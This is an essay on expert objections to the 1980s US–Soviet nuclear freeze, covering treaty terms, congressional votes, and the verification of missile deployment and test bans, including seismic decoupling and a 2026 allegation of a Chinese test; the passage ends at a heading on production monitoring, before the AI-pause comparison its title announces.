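# Arms-control experts' objections to the bilateral nuclear freeze of the 1980s, and the case of an AI pause

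## What the freeze proposed and which experts opposed it

The nuclear freeze was a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Randall Forsberg, who ran a small defence research institute in Massachusetts, put it into writing in 1980. By 1982 a mass movement supported it. An AP/NBC poll that April found that 74 percent of respondents favoured a verifiable freeze by both sides and 18 percent opposed it. In November voters approved freeze measures on 25 of 28 state and local ballots, according to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in the National Academies' 1985 survey of arms control.

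Many professional nuclear strategists objected that nobody could verify a freeze, and that it would preserve Soviet advantages, ban useful modernisation and delay negotiated reductions. Other specialists, several of them former senior officials, thought these objections weak or irrelevant. Critics now raise similar objections to proposals for an AI pause, meaning an agreed or legislated halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power.

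The US government had proposed freezes before Forsberg did. In 1964 it formally proposed a partial freeze on strategic missiles, bombers and defences, which the Soviet government rejected because it would leave the Soviet Union stuck in an inferior position. In 1982 the Reagan administration made the same objection on behalf of the United States. In 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual suspension of further strategic deployments, but no suspension followed. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations recalled that vote when he opened two days of expert hearings on the freeze in September 1982. The Federation of American Scientists' *To What Extent Can the Arms Race Be Frozen?* (1982) consists of excerpts from the transcript and is one of the better records of specialists questioning each other about the details.

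### The weapons and the treaties

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device, and a delivery system is the missile or aircraft that carries it to the target. Each superpower held some 20,000 to 30,000 warheads in the early 1980s. The argument was mostly about "strategic" warheads, which could reach the other superpower's homeland. Both countries had a "triad" of delivery systems for these: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), mostly in underground silos; ballistic missiles on submarines; and bombers. Silo missiles are accurate, but the enemy knows where they are. Submarines are very hard to find, though their missiles were less accurate in that period. Bombers are slow and have to get through air defences, but a president can call them back.

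Accuracy mattered because of counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it uses them. By the 1980s many missiles carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target (MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), so one missile could in principle destroy several silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the opening minutes of a war has a reason to fire them as soon as its radars show an attack, which could be a false alarm.

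Besides strategic forces, the arsenals included intermediate-range missiles, which could strike across Europe, and many short-range weapons. Many of these shorter-range systems caused trouble for every version of the freeze because they were dual-capable, meaning the same fighter-bomber or artillery piece could deliver a nuclear or a conventional munition.

Parity meant rough overall equality between two quite different forces. The Soviet Union had more and bigger land-based missiles. The United States had more warheads because it had put so many on submarines and bombers. Whether these differences cancelled out was the most political question in the dispute.

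Two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had already capped some of this. Lowenthal and Freedman explained to members of Congress in *Nuclear Freeze* (1982) that SALT I in 1972 restricted defences against ballistic missiles and limited ICBM and submarine launchers to 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because its lead in MIRVs gave it more warheads. SALT II, signed in June 1979, set an overall ceiling of 2,250 launchers, with lower limits for particular categories and some restrictions on improving existing weapons. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty. The Senate never ratified it, though both countries went on observing it. The Reagan administration renamed the process the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and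 opened the new talks in June 1982.

The SALT negotiators capped launchers because one country can count them from outside another. Each side relied on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts. Moscow had long resisted on-site inspection, in which one side sends people or instruments to the other's facilities. Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering evidence of what the other side does, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether it complies. A ban on production went well beyond anything the SALT negotiators had relied on national technical means to monitor.

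### What Forsberg's freeze would stop and allow

Forsberg had worked as an editor at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and was studying for a doctorate in military policy at MIT. In 1979 some American peace groups were calling for the United States alone to stop the arms race. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* says Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. The result was the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980. Forsberg later said, in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to draw people in.

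The core of the Call takes up three sentences. Fuller terms followed in November 1982, when Forsberg, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article for Scientific American, argued that the halt had to be complete, partly because a complete halt would be easier to check. Taking the two texts together, the National Academies listed what would have to stop:

- production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons;
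- test explosions of nuclear weapons;
- fabrication and assembly of warheads;
- testing, production and deployment of all missiles designed to deliver nuclear warheads;
- testing, production and deployment of new types of aircraft designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons, and of additional aircraft of the existing types.

Under the freeze, each side could still repair its existing weapons with new parts and, where necessary, replace a worn-out missile or aircraft with another of the same type. Supporters pointed to the later models of the B-52 bomber, which the US Air Force had received in 1960–62 and expected to fly through the 1990s. Submarines were exempt, so a navy could build a new one for each it retired, as long as the new one carried only existing missiles. Some reactors could keep running under safeguards to make tritium, a form of hydrogen in thermonuclear weapons that needs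 regular replenishing because its half-life is about 12 years. The freeze also didn't cover non-nuclear air defences or anti-submarine weapons.

Forsberg and other supporters offered three alternative rules for dual-capable aircraft, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. The freeze could allow countries to keep building the aircraft with conventional equipment only, allow them to build only one-for-one replacements, or exclude the aircraft and control the warheads instead. None of these rules seems to have been very satisfactory, since supporters offered three rather than one.

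The freeze covered every kind of nuclear weapon because a limit on one kind tends to push money and effort into the others. It banned production as well as deployment because each side could otherwise stockpile missiles and deploy them rapidly when the agreement ended, which arms controllers call breakout. Supporters expected the ban on missile tests to improve stability slowly. A surprise attack on a thousand silos requires nearly every missile to work as designed, whereas retaliation against cities requires only some of them to work, so a gradual loss of confidence in untested missiles should discourage the attacker more than the defender. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and long-time government adviser, doubted that even retaliatory forces could do without tests. He said at the 1982 hearings that nobody could rely on submarine missiles without firing one occasionally.

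The same hearings showed how much the short text left undefined. Carl Duckett, a former head of science and technology at the CIA, asked Forsberg whether "production" meant final assembly or the manufacture of the hundreds of components in a weapon. Forsberg said it meant extracting uranium and plutonium for weapons (fuel production for naval reactors could continue), making the nuclear parts, and assembling them with the other components. Forsberg also said the freeze was meant to last five or ten years while the two sides negotiated reductions. Duckett liked the time limit, but Garwin thought it dangerous because both sides would spend the freeze preparing for its end and would then be under "almost irresistible pressure" to break out.

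### The versions in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced the best-known legislative version on 10 March 1982. Like the Call, it covered testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems, with reductions to follow. But Kennedy and Hatfield asked the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, whereas the Call asked them to adopt one. This left every hard question to negotiators, including what counted as a delivery system, what to do about dual-capable aircraft, how to inspect, and when to begin, so a senator could vote for the resolution without holding a view on any of them.

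State ballot measures worded the freeze differently. Californians backed a proposal that both countries "immediately halt" testing, production and deployment in a way that each could verify, while the Michigan measure also urged Congress to move the money saved to civilian use. The House version of June 1982 added prompt approval of SALT II, provided that the United States could adequately verify it. In May 1983 the House passed a version with so many amendments that both supporters and opponents claimed victory.

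On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze text with one that put reductions before a freeze. On 4 May 1983 it passed an amended freeze resolution by 278 to 149. On 31 October 1983 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table, in effect to kill, a freeze amendment from Kennedy. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the 1983 House resolution was non-binding and that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time.

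The freeze was never a single proposal. The National Academies found no "authoritative" detailed statement of its provisions, and Time's *Freeze No, Deployment Yes* put the number of plans in circulation in the hundreds. This makes some of the expert criticism hard to assess. One complaint was that a freeze would forbid new missile submarines, which are about the most stabilising nuclear weapons because an enemy cannot find and attack them. That is a fair reading of the Kennedy–Hatfield wording, which did not mention submarines, but Forsberg had exempted them, and so did the 1983 House text.

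Critics warned that American bombers would stay frozen while Soviet air defences went on improving, which was true under Forsberg's terms. In 1983 the House tried to meet this objection by adding anti-bomber defences and systems that threaten submarines to the list of things to freeze. Critics then reasonably replied that the longer list would be harder to verify and slower to negotiate. The Soviet government's own freeze proposal, which it took to the United Nations in October 1983, differed in that it would have let each side keep testing missiles it had already deployed.

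### Critics who thought the United States was behind

President Reagan rejected the freeze on 31 March 1982 because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". Most of his officials and the conservative research institutes argued from the same premise. If one side is ahead, a freeze on both sides preserves its lead, however it is drafted.

In the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), the policy analyst Jeffrey Barlow tried to prove the premise with numbers. Throw-weight in the table is the weight a missile can carry, including the warheads and their compartment.

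| Measure, from the Heritage Foundation | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 |
| Bombers, including medium-range | 376 | 835 |
| Missile throw-weight, million pounds | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 |
| Equivalent megatons | 2,107 | 8,440 |

The Soviet Union did lead in missile launchers and throw-weight, and freeze supporters did not deny that it had more and larger missiles. Two other rows are more doubtful. The bomber count includes medium-range aircraft, but freeze supporters counted only intercontinental bombers and found a large American lead.

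Equivalent megatonnage is a rough measure of how much urban area a force could destroy. The formula is N × Y^(2/3), where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. The exponent is less than one because the area a blast flattens grows more slowly than its yield. By this formula, one 24-megaton warhead, Barlow's estimate for the largest Soviet missile, counts for about 8.3, although it can hit only one city and would destroy an area much bigger than most cities. Barlow acknowledged in a note that formulas that correct for this give different figures. The fourfold Soviet advantage in that row therefore reflects the size of Soviet warheads more than what the Soviet Union could do with them.

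Colin Gray, a strategist at the National Institute for Public Policy, challenged the idea of an arms race. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) followed the nuclear theorist Albert Wohlstetter in holding that the term misleads as much as it informs, though he allowed that the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable when seen from a distance. The Heritage paper argued more crudely that the Soviet Union had raced through the 1970s while the United States had stopped, so a mutual halt would reward the Soviet Union.

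Many of these critics did not reject every freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution, endorsed by Reagan, for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the quarrel had become less about the idea of a freeze than about whether to freeze or reduce first. The order mattered a good deal because, under Jackson and Warner's plan, both sides could keep building until negotiators agreed on the cuts.

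### Critics who accepted parity

Arms controllers who had supported SALT doubted whether the freeze would work. Most of them thought American and Soviet nuclear forces were roughly equal, so they could not easily dismiss it as favoring Moscow.

Steven Miller is a good example because he spent half of his March 1982 article, *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, attacking the administration. Miller, then assistant director of a Harvard centre for security studies, responded to Secretary of State Alexander Haig's warning that a freeze would have "devastating" consequences by locking in American inferiority. He agreed that the numbers in Europe favoured the Soviet Union, but pointed out that weapons there were a small part of the total and that the United States led in strategic warheads by about 9,000 to 7,000. He also noted, as the administration had not, that most of the new American weapons would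 not be in place until the mid-to-late 1980s, while the Soviet Union was already deploying new missiles, so a halt would restrict the Soviet Union more in the short run.

Miller then argued that the freeze was less simple than it looked. Closing the known factories would not show that no others existed. Governments could limit tests of whole missiles, but laboratory tests of components are hard to control. Soviet leaders might object, as the Reagan administration did, that a freeze would preserve their own side's weaknesses, and public opinion at home would not pressure them to drop the objection. Everything depended on the specific terms negotiators gave the resolution, and he expected that work to be "as long and tangled" as SALT. He thought SALT II was perhaps the only way to get some kind of freeze soon.

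The Harvard Nuclear Study Group reached a similar conclusion. Its members were Albert Carnesale, Paul Doty, Stanley Hoffmann, Samuel Huntington, Joseph Nye and Scott Sagan, and their 1983 book *Living with Nuclear Weapons* probably came closest to stating the mainstream academic view. They called both the pursuit of superiority and nuclear disarmament "atomic escapism", according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Research Reports*. According to Lane, in *Ivy Students, Faculty Split on Nukes*, they saw practical difficulties in both the freeze and Reagan's START proposals, and recommended "serious efforts to achieve various partial freezes", meaning halts limited to certain weapons or activities. They also wanted the United States to deploy its new Pershing II missiles in Europe, which a comprehensive freeze would have prevented.

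These specialists' most widely shared objection was that a freeze would take too long. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control* describes a January 1983 symposium that brought them together with freeze campaigners because the two camps had been drifting apart. Much of the arms-control community insisted that the campaigners' proposal would take many years at best. This hurt the movement because the hope of quick, visible results kept it going. Garwin had already told the 1982 hearings that a comprehensive freeze was unfeasible for the time being, only because nobody had done the technical studies, which he thought would take about two years. He did not think the United States was behind, and he doubted that matching Soviet counterforce was worth doing.

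A few critics fit neither camp. The physicist Harold Lewis (1983) objected that freeze proposals did nothing to keep the nuclear powers from going to war with each other or, if war came, to make the losing side afraid to use nuclear weapons. He thought these were the things that prevent nuclear war.

### Experts who backed it

The freeze had support from people with as much experience as its critics. Paul Warnke, a former director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief SALT negotiator, told the 1982 hearings, "I completely support the idea of a freeze." He argued that a country cannot reduce its forces while increasing them. He saw a freeze as what step-by-step negotiation should lead to, not as a "magical alternative" to it.

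Warnke and Forsberg both said they wanted a freeze, but when pressed on details, Warnke wanted a looser one. He would have let the United States replace land-based missiles with Trident I submarine missiles, which it was already deploying, under ceilings that came down over time. Forsberg would have stopped making the Trident I, except to replace worn-out ones.

Herbert Scoville, president of the Arms Control Association, answered the verification objection by arguing that it is easier to check a rule that stops everything than one that allows some programmes and caps others. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, addressed the problem of delay. At the hearings he suggested combining agreements that diplomats had already drafted or studied (SALT II, a nuclear test ban and a cutoff in the production of weapons material) into an initial freeze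 while the studies of everything else went ahead. Garwin, a leading sceptic, agreed that this was technically feasible and could be ready for signature within a couple of months if the political will existed, which put him fairly close to von Hippel, a leading supporter.

On strategy, Harold Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) wrote that opposition to a freeze and support for counterforce programmes were to a considerable degree "two sides of the same coin". If that is right, much of the dispute was about whether the United States should have more silo-destroying missiles, and people who wanted them would have opposed even a perfectly verifiable freeze.

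An expert's name on a freeze petition is weak evidence that the expert thought a comprehensive freeze could be negotiated or verified. The National Academies reported that some SALT supporters shared the doubts about the freeze but endorsed it to press the Reagan administration to resume negotiations. The pressure may have worked. Michael Nacht, a Harvard arms-control specialist, told The Harvard Crimson in June 1982 that Reagan's new negotiating offer was as much a political initiative for domestic purposes as anything else.

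## Could a halt to testing and deployment be monitored?

Experts disagreed much less about monitoring deployed missiles and flight tests than about monitoring production. According to the National Academies, analysts who had defended the SALT treaties as verifiable had doubts mainly about verifying the production ban and the limits on small or dual-capable weapons. The Reagan administration also doubted that anyone could verify the deployment of every type of delivery system, and it did not accept that a ban on nuclear tests was verifiable.

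*Verification of a Freeze* (1982), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, made one of the more detailed public cases that a freeze could be monitored. In it, two staff members, Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas, sketched a model freeze and explained how to monitor each part. Their chart used two scales, one for the percentage uncertainty in a count and one for the chances out of 100 of detecting a banned act. A freeze needs both because monitors would have to count the thousands of weapons that remain after deployment stops, but under a complete halt to testing they would only have to determine whether a test took place.

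### Counting deployed weapons

Silos are the easiest to count because building one takes months of digging and concrete work, usually in open country, and the finished silo doesn't move. American photographic satellites passed over the same ground repeatedly. The KH-11 sent back digital pictures, and analysts who spotted something new could request a closer look from a second type of satellite, Big Bird, or from satellites that returned high-resolution film. Controllers used weather satellites to learn when the clouds had cleared.

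Missile submarines can be counted without finding them at sea. A submarine spends a long time in a building yard and returns to a known port, and the hatches on its deck show how many missiles it can carry. Bombers stand on airfields in plain view, but it was hard to decide which aircraft to count, because the Soviet Union flew the Bear and the Bison both as strategic bombers and on reconnaissance and naval missions. The SALT II negotiators eventually agreed on a complicated system that relied partly on differences visible from outside. They also argued at length about whether another Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, was a heavy bomber.

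Satellite photographs show how many launchers a country has, but not whether there is a missile inside a closed silo or how many more are in a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that this mattered a good deal for any agreement on missile numbers, because a country that gave up missiles but kept the launchers could secretly put extra missiles back into existing silos or submarine tubes. Satellites also cannot photograph the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Under SALT II, every missile of a given type was therefore counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had ever tested on that type, so the count of deployed warheads depended partly on watching flight tests.

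Mobile missiles are harder to monitor because their launchers are vehicles, which can move between two satellite passes and park in a shed or under trees. The main case was the SS-20, the Soviet intermediate-range missile aimed at Europe and Asia. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, testified that counting mobile missiles was "more difficult than counting silos" but "a manageable task", and that the United States could estimate the number of SS-20 launchers with reasonable confidence. He added that the uncertainty could grow if the Soviet Union made a special effort to conceal them or did without central support bases. But to hide a force large enough to matter, the Soviet Union would also have to conceal production, support and training exercises, and a force scattered without bases would be harder to operate.

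Paine and Karas thought the Reagan administration had conceded by its own conduct that a halt to deployment could be monitored. The administration complained that it couldn't target the SS-20 because the missile moved about, yet regularly published exact numbers of launchers. It was even confident enough to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its own moratorium on SS-20s in Europe by finishing bases it had begun earlier. This is good evidence that the United States could count launchers in peacetime. The complaint about targeting may still have been sincere, because analysts can count launchers using months of photographs of bases, but targeting a launcher requires knowing where it is at that moment.

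Cruise missiles are small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Paine and Karas argued that ground-launched ones would still be detectable from their transport, guards and launch-control vehicles, and from the main bases where they would stay in peacetime. Their case was weaker for sea-launched cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and fit on many ships. They proposed confining the nuclear ones to vessels that both sides already recognised as having a nuclear role, and perhaps banning long-range conventional ones from all other vessels to make checking easier. It is hard to imagine the US Navy giving up useful non-nuclear weapons for that purpose.

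For dual-capable aircraft and artillery, freeze supporters relied on a retired intelligence official's view that each side had a fairly good idea which of the other's units actually had a nuclear mission, because those units trained, communicated and guarded their weapons differently. Many SALT supporters were unconvinced and told the National Academies that checking such weapons might require unrealistically intrusive inspection.

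### Watching missile tests

A long-range missile test is easy to detect. Satellite pictures show the crew preparing at the launch site, and infrared sensors on early-warning satellites pick up the plume when the engines light. The United States had listening posts near most of the major Soviet test ranges, including posts in Turkey, Norway and, by the early 1980s, western China. These posts and a satellite called Rhyolite recorded telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers. At the far end of the flight, Cobra Dane, a giant radar in Alaska, tracked the dummy warheads while they were still high up, and Cobra Judy, a radar on a ship, tracked them on the way down.

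An analyst can estimate a missile's weight and how much it can carry from readings of its thrust, fuel and acceleration. Radar shows how many objects separate from the missile and how fast each one falls, which helps to distinguish a new warhead from an old one. An agreement can then define a "new" missile by percentage changes in its size and performance, as SALT II did. Paine and Karas estimated that proving a new design or a major modification takes 20 to 30 firings. If each firing had an even chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, the chance that all of 20 firings would do so would be about one in a million.

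The Soviet Union could make telemetry less useful by encrypting it, and this was one of the treaty violations the Reagan administration alleged in January 1984 (Pike and Rich, 1984). Encryption matters less under a complete ban on flight tests because it cannot conceal the launch. Paul Warnke, the former SALT negotiator, argued at the Federation of American Scientists' hearings in September 1982 that a complete ban would be easier to verify than a partial one. He gave the example of submarine missiles, which engineers usually fire first from a pad on land. If a treaty banned only tests of land-based missiles, a country could test one and claim it was a submarine missile.

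Whether either side could live with a complete ban depended partly on how much testing its weapons needed. Richard Garwin, the physicist who told the same hearings that submarine missiles needed an occasional firing, saw no great need to go on exploding warheads. But a missile has many small parts, such as seals, that can fail, and he found the evidence from actually firing one "compelling". He thought a few firings would be enough, because engineers find out exactly what went wrong when a missile fails. They could also learn a lot by bolting a missile down and lighting its engines. The Apollo programme had depended on such ground tests, since nobody could afford to fire a large number of moon rockets to check that they worked.

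Garwin then said that a country could manage with no missile firings, but that he saw no advantage in requiring this. Both countries kept launching satellites on rockets much like their missiles. If an agreement banned military firings, he expected the military and civilian rockets to grow more alike, until every satellite launch was also a missile test. He thought the United States had already done something like this when a Titan rocket released several communications satellites in one flight, much as a MIRVed missile releases its warheads. This is a serious problem for Forsberg's hope that untested missiles would gradually lose their value for a first strike, because in a country with a busy space programme they might lose it more slowly or not at all.

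If the agreement allowed a few firings to check old missiles, monitors would have to distinguish these from tests of improvements. Alton Frye, who chaired the hearings, raised this problem with Carl Duckett, the former CIA official. Duckett said that the Soviet Union tended to test its weapons fully before deploying them and that American monitoring would detect any significant change in what a weapon could do. He was "very confident" of catching such changes early over a five-year period, particularly in ICBMs, but was not comfortable about a much longer one. Nobody had yet lived under a long freeze, and he expected some people to start looking for ways around it.

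His main worry was space. Engineers could test a new guidance system extensively on space launches, never fly it on a missile, and then put it into production, perhaps within months. He did not see how an agreement could limit missile guidance without also severely limiting space activity, and he admitted that he had no surefire way to verify such limits. He thought it difficult to develop a weapon in space without a full test through the atmosphere, and had argued against American schemes for doing so, but he could not rule out that it could be done given many years.

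Forsberg answered that observers could attend routine missile maintenance, at announced times or at random, to check that nobody was fitting new guidance systems. She also thought that a few clandestine upgrades would not matter enough to justify giving up the whole freeze. Whether she was right depends on what the upgrades were. Paine and Karas conceded that small modifications made during permitted maintenance would be considerably harder to detect than a new missile. Counterforce depends on accuracy, which can be improved by changing components without altering the missile's size or weight. Duckett's five years of confidence applied to "significant" changes, and he did not say how much accuracy had to improve for a change to count as significant.

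Duckett and Warnke agreed on more than their roles might suggest. Warnke wanted a right to demand inspections if suspicious tests occurred under a lasting freeze, and Duckett supported that. Duckett also praised the private commission that SALT had set up to discuss compliance. He said the two sides had raised their complaints there bluntly and settled nearly all of them quickly.

### Underground explosions

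The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had driven nuclear testing underground, where the main evidence of a test is the shaking of the ground. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, so it mostly produces compressional waves. An earthquake, caused by rock slipping along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and they locate the source from the times the waves reach different stations.

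They estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, m, which is a logarithmic measure of the height of the recorded waves. Its relation to the yield Y, in kilotons of TNT, has the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where a and b come from explosions of known yield. The value of a depends on the rock, because hard rock carries the waves better than soft or broken rock. Someone who uses the wrong a will get the wrong yield even from a perfect recording. This was part of the trouble with the unratified Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped tests at 150 kilotons and which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking. Pike and Rich noted that the treaty itself required the two sides to exchange the data that would help settle the matter, so the best way to resolve the charge was to ratify it. Warnke thought a complete ban would raise fewer questions than a 150-kiloton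 limit, since a monitor would no longer need to know the exact size of a test.

The best-known technical objection to a complete test ban was that a country could muffle its tests, a technique called decoupling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough cavern, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, and the walls flex instead of being crushed. Much less energy then goes into seismic waves. An early paper, *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, put the reduction at about 300-fold. It compared the calculated signal of a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with the measured signal of Rainier, a real 1.7-kiloton test in volcanic rock in Nevada, so the factor of 300 includes the difference between the two kinds of rock.

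Experiments soon showed that the effect was real. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* describes paired explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, with charges from 20 pounds to a ton, one of each pair in a cavity and the other packed tightly into the salt. Theory had predicted a factor of 130 there. American scientists then used nuclear explosives in a Mississippi salt dome in 1964 and 1966, with the first explosion making the cavity for the second. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates a similar Soviet pair to 1971 and 1976. According to a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, summarised in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the largest reduction on record in salt is about 70-fold, and the factor for hard rock is only 20 to 40.

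These factors differ enough to change the argument. Magnitude is logarithmic, so muffling a signal by a factor of D lowers its magnitude by log₁₀ D. A 1.1-kiloton Soviet test in salt in 1966 registered magnitude 4.5 and can serve as a reference. The last column of the table starts from half a kiloton, roughly the smallest ordinary test the present worldwide network can reliably identify, and assumes that the signal grows in proportion to the yield.

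| Muffling factor | Drop in magnitude | Magnitude of a muffled 1.1-kiloton test | Largest muffled test that would look like 0.5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, the early calculation | 2.5 | 2.0 | 150 kilotons |
| 70, the record in salt | 1.8 | 2.7 | 35 kilotons |
| 20 to 40, hard rock | 1.3 to 1.6 | 3.2 to 2.9 | 10 to 20 kilotons |

If muffling cut the signal by a factor of 300, a country could in principle hide a test as large as the 1974 treaty allowed, and a complete ban would be worth very little. Even the lower factors leave room for tests of militarily useful size. The practical obstacle is the cavern, because its volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. A 35-kiloton test needs a cavern with 70 times the volume needed for a half-kiloton test. In *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, a report from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, Garbin accepted that muffling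 could cut the signal by as much as a hundredfold and wrote that the real problem was the expense of mining the hole. The country would also have to dispose of the rock without any satellite photographing it.

By the time the freeze campaign began, negotiators of a comprehensive test ban had already agreed on some ways to verify it. Under Carter, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had accepted unmanned seismic stations on each other's territory, and on-site inspections when exchanges of data failed to clear up a suspicious event. Paine and Karas estimated that at least half the details remained open. They thought that many people who said a ban couldn't be verified really objected to the ban itself, and Warnke said much the same about officials who wanted warheads for new cruise missiles. They may have been right about these motives, but that does not answer the technical objection.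 Most of the evidence that did answer it came after the freeze campaign had faded.

### The stations in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes what followed. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, consulted his colleagues and sought the government's approval over a weekend, then signed.

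American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986. They set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from the noise at the surface. They had chosen seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use. Later the two teams set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves, which is needed to determine *a* in the formula above.

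A recording from September 1979 shows why the higher frequencies were useful. A seismic array in Norway was picking up a distant earthquake when a much smaller signal arrived from Kazakhstan. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the earthquake dominates the recording. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, a spike stands out, which seismologists determined came from a nuclear test of only half a kiloton. They had detected it without any Soviet help. The comparison appeared in a technical report in November 1984, too late to inform most of the freeze debate.

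Von Hippel and his co-authors, who had campaigned for a test ban, now call the 300-fold claim exaggerated, and the measured factors support them. Their stations showed that the Soviet government was willing to let foreign scientists with instruments stay near its main test site, which many critics in 1982 had thought very unlikely. But the stations surrounded a known site during a moratorium, so they could not show how well a network would detect a muffled test elsewhere. In August 1986 the House of Representatives nevertheless voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium that led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

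### What the test-ban network can and cannot settle

That treaty has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine of the required states, including the United States, China and Russia. Its monitoring network has operated for years anyway. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network, counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Liang cites two specialists who think it may detect explosions of a few tons at a known test site, where old recordings are available for comparison.

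In late 2025 President Trump said that other countries were testing nuclear weapons and that the United States would do so too. In *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025), David Cortright, a veteran of the freeze campaign, called the claim about other countries incorrect. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and using decoupling to hide its testing. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

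The public evidence is a very small seismic signal, which American officials put at magnitude 2.75. China's known tests at its Lop Nor site between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the smallest made seismic waves about 140 times as high. By the rough scaling used in the table, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary explosion of about 20 tons, or one of 370 to 750 tons muffled in hard rock. The signal's size is therefore as consistent with a small earthquake as with the American account.

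The CTBTO reported two events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level at which it can identify a test, and said it could not determine their cause from these data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) noted that the CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, also found a signal and thought its strong compressional waves could point to an explosion. It cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and that it could not locate the event precisely. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge.

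On-site inspection is the obvious next step, but the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that the treaty allows it only after entry into force. Freeze supporters had always counted on inspections to settle doubtful cases, so the 2020 case is a poor test of their full proposal. It does support the critics' narrower point that remote instruments cannot verify a ban down to zero yield.

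According to the National Academy's 2012 study, tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its implosion designs. But the superpowers of 1982 had each tested hundreds of times, so they would probably have gained little by cheating below the threshold. Garwin said then that there was "nothing really we want to do with nuclear weapons now".

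The two governments have been discussing the issue privately, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The United States is still trying to improve its detection of muffled, or "decoupled", tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the US set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site on 30 September 2026 to collect data on what a decoupled explosion looks like.

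## Could a halt to production be monitored?

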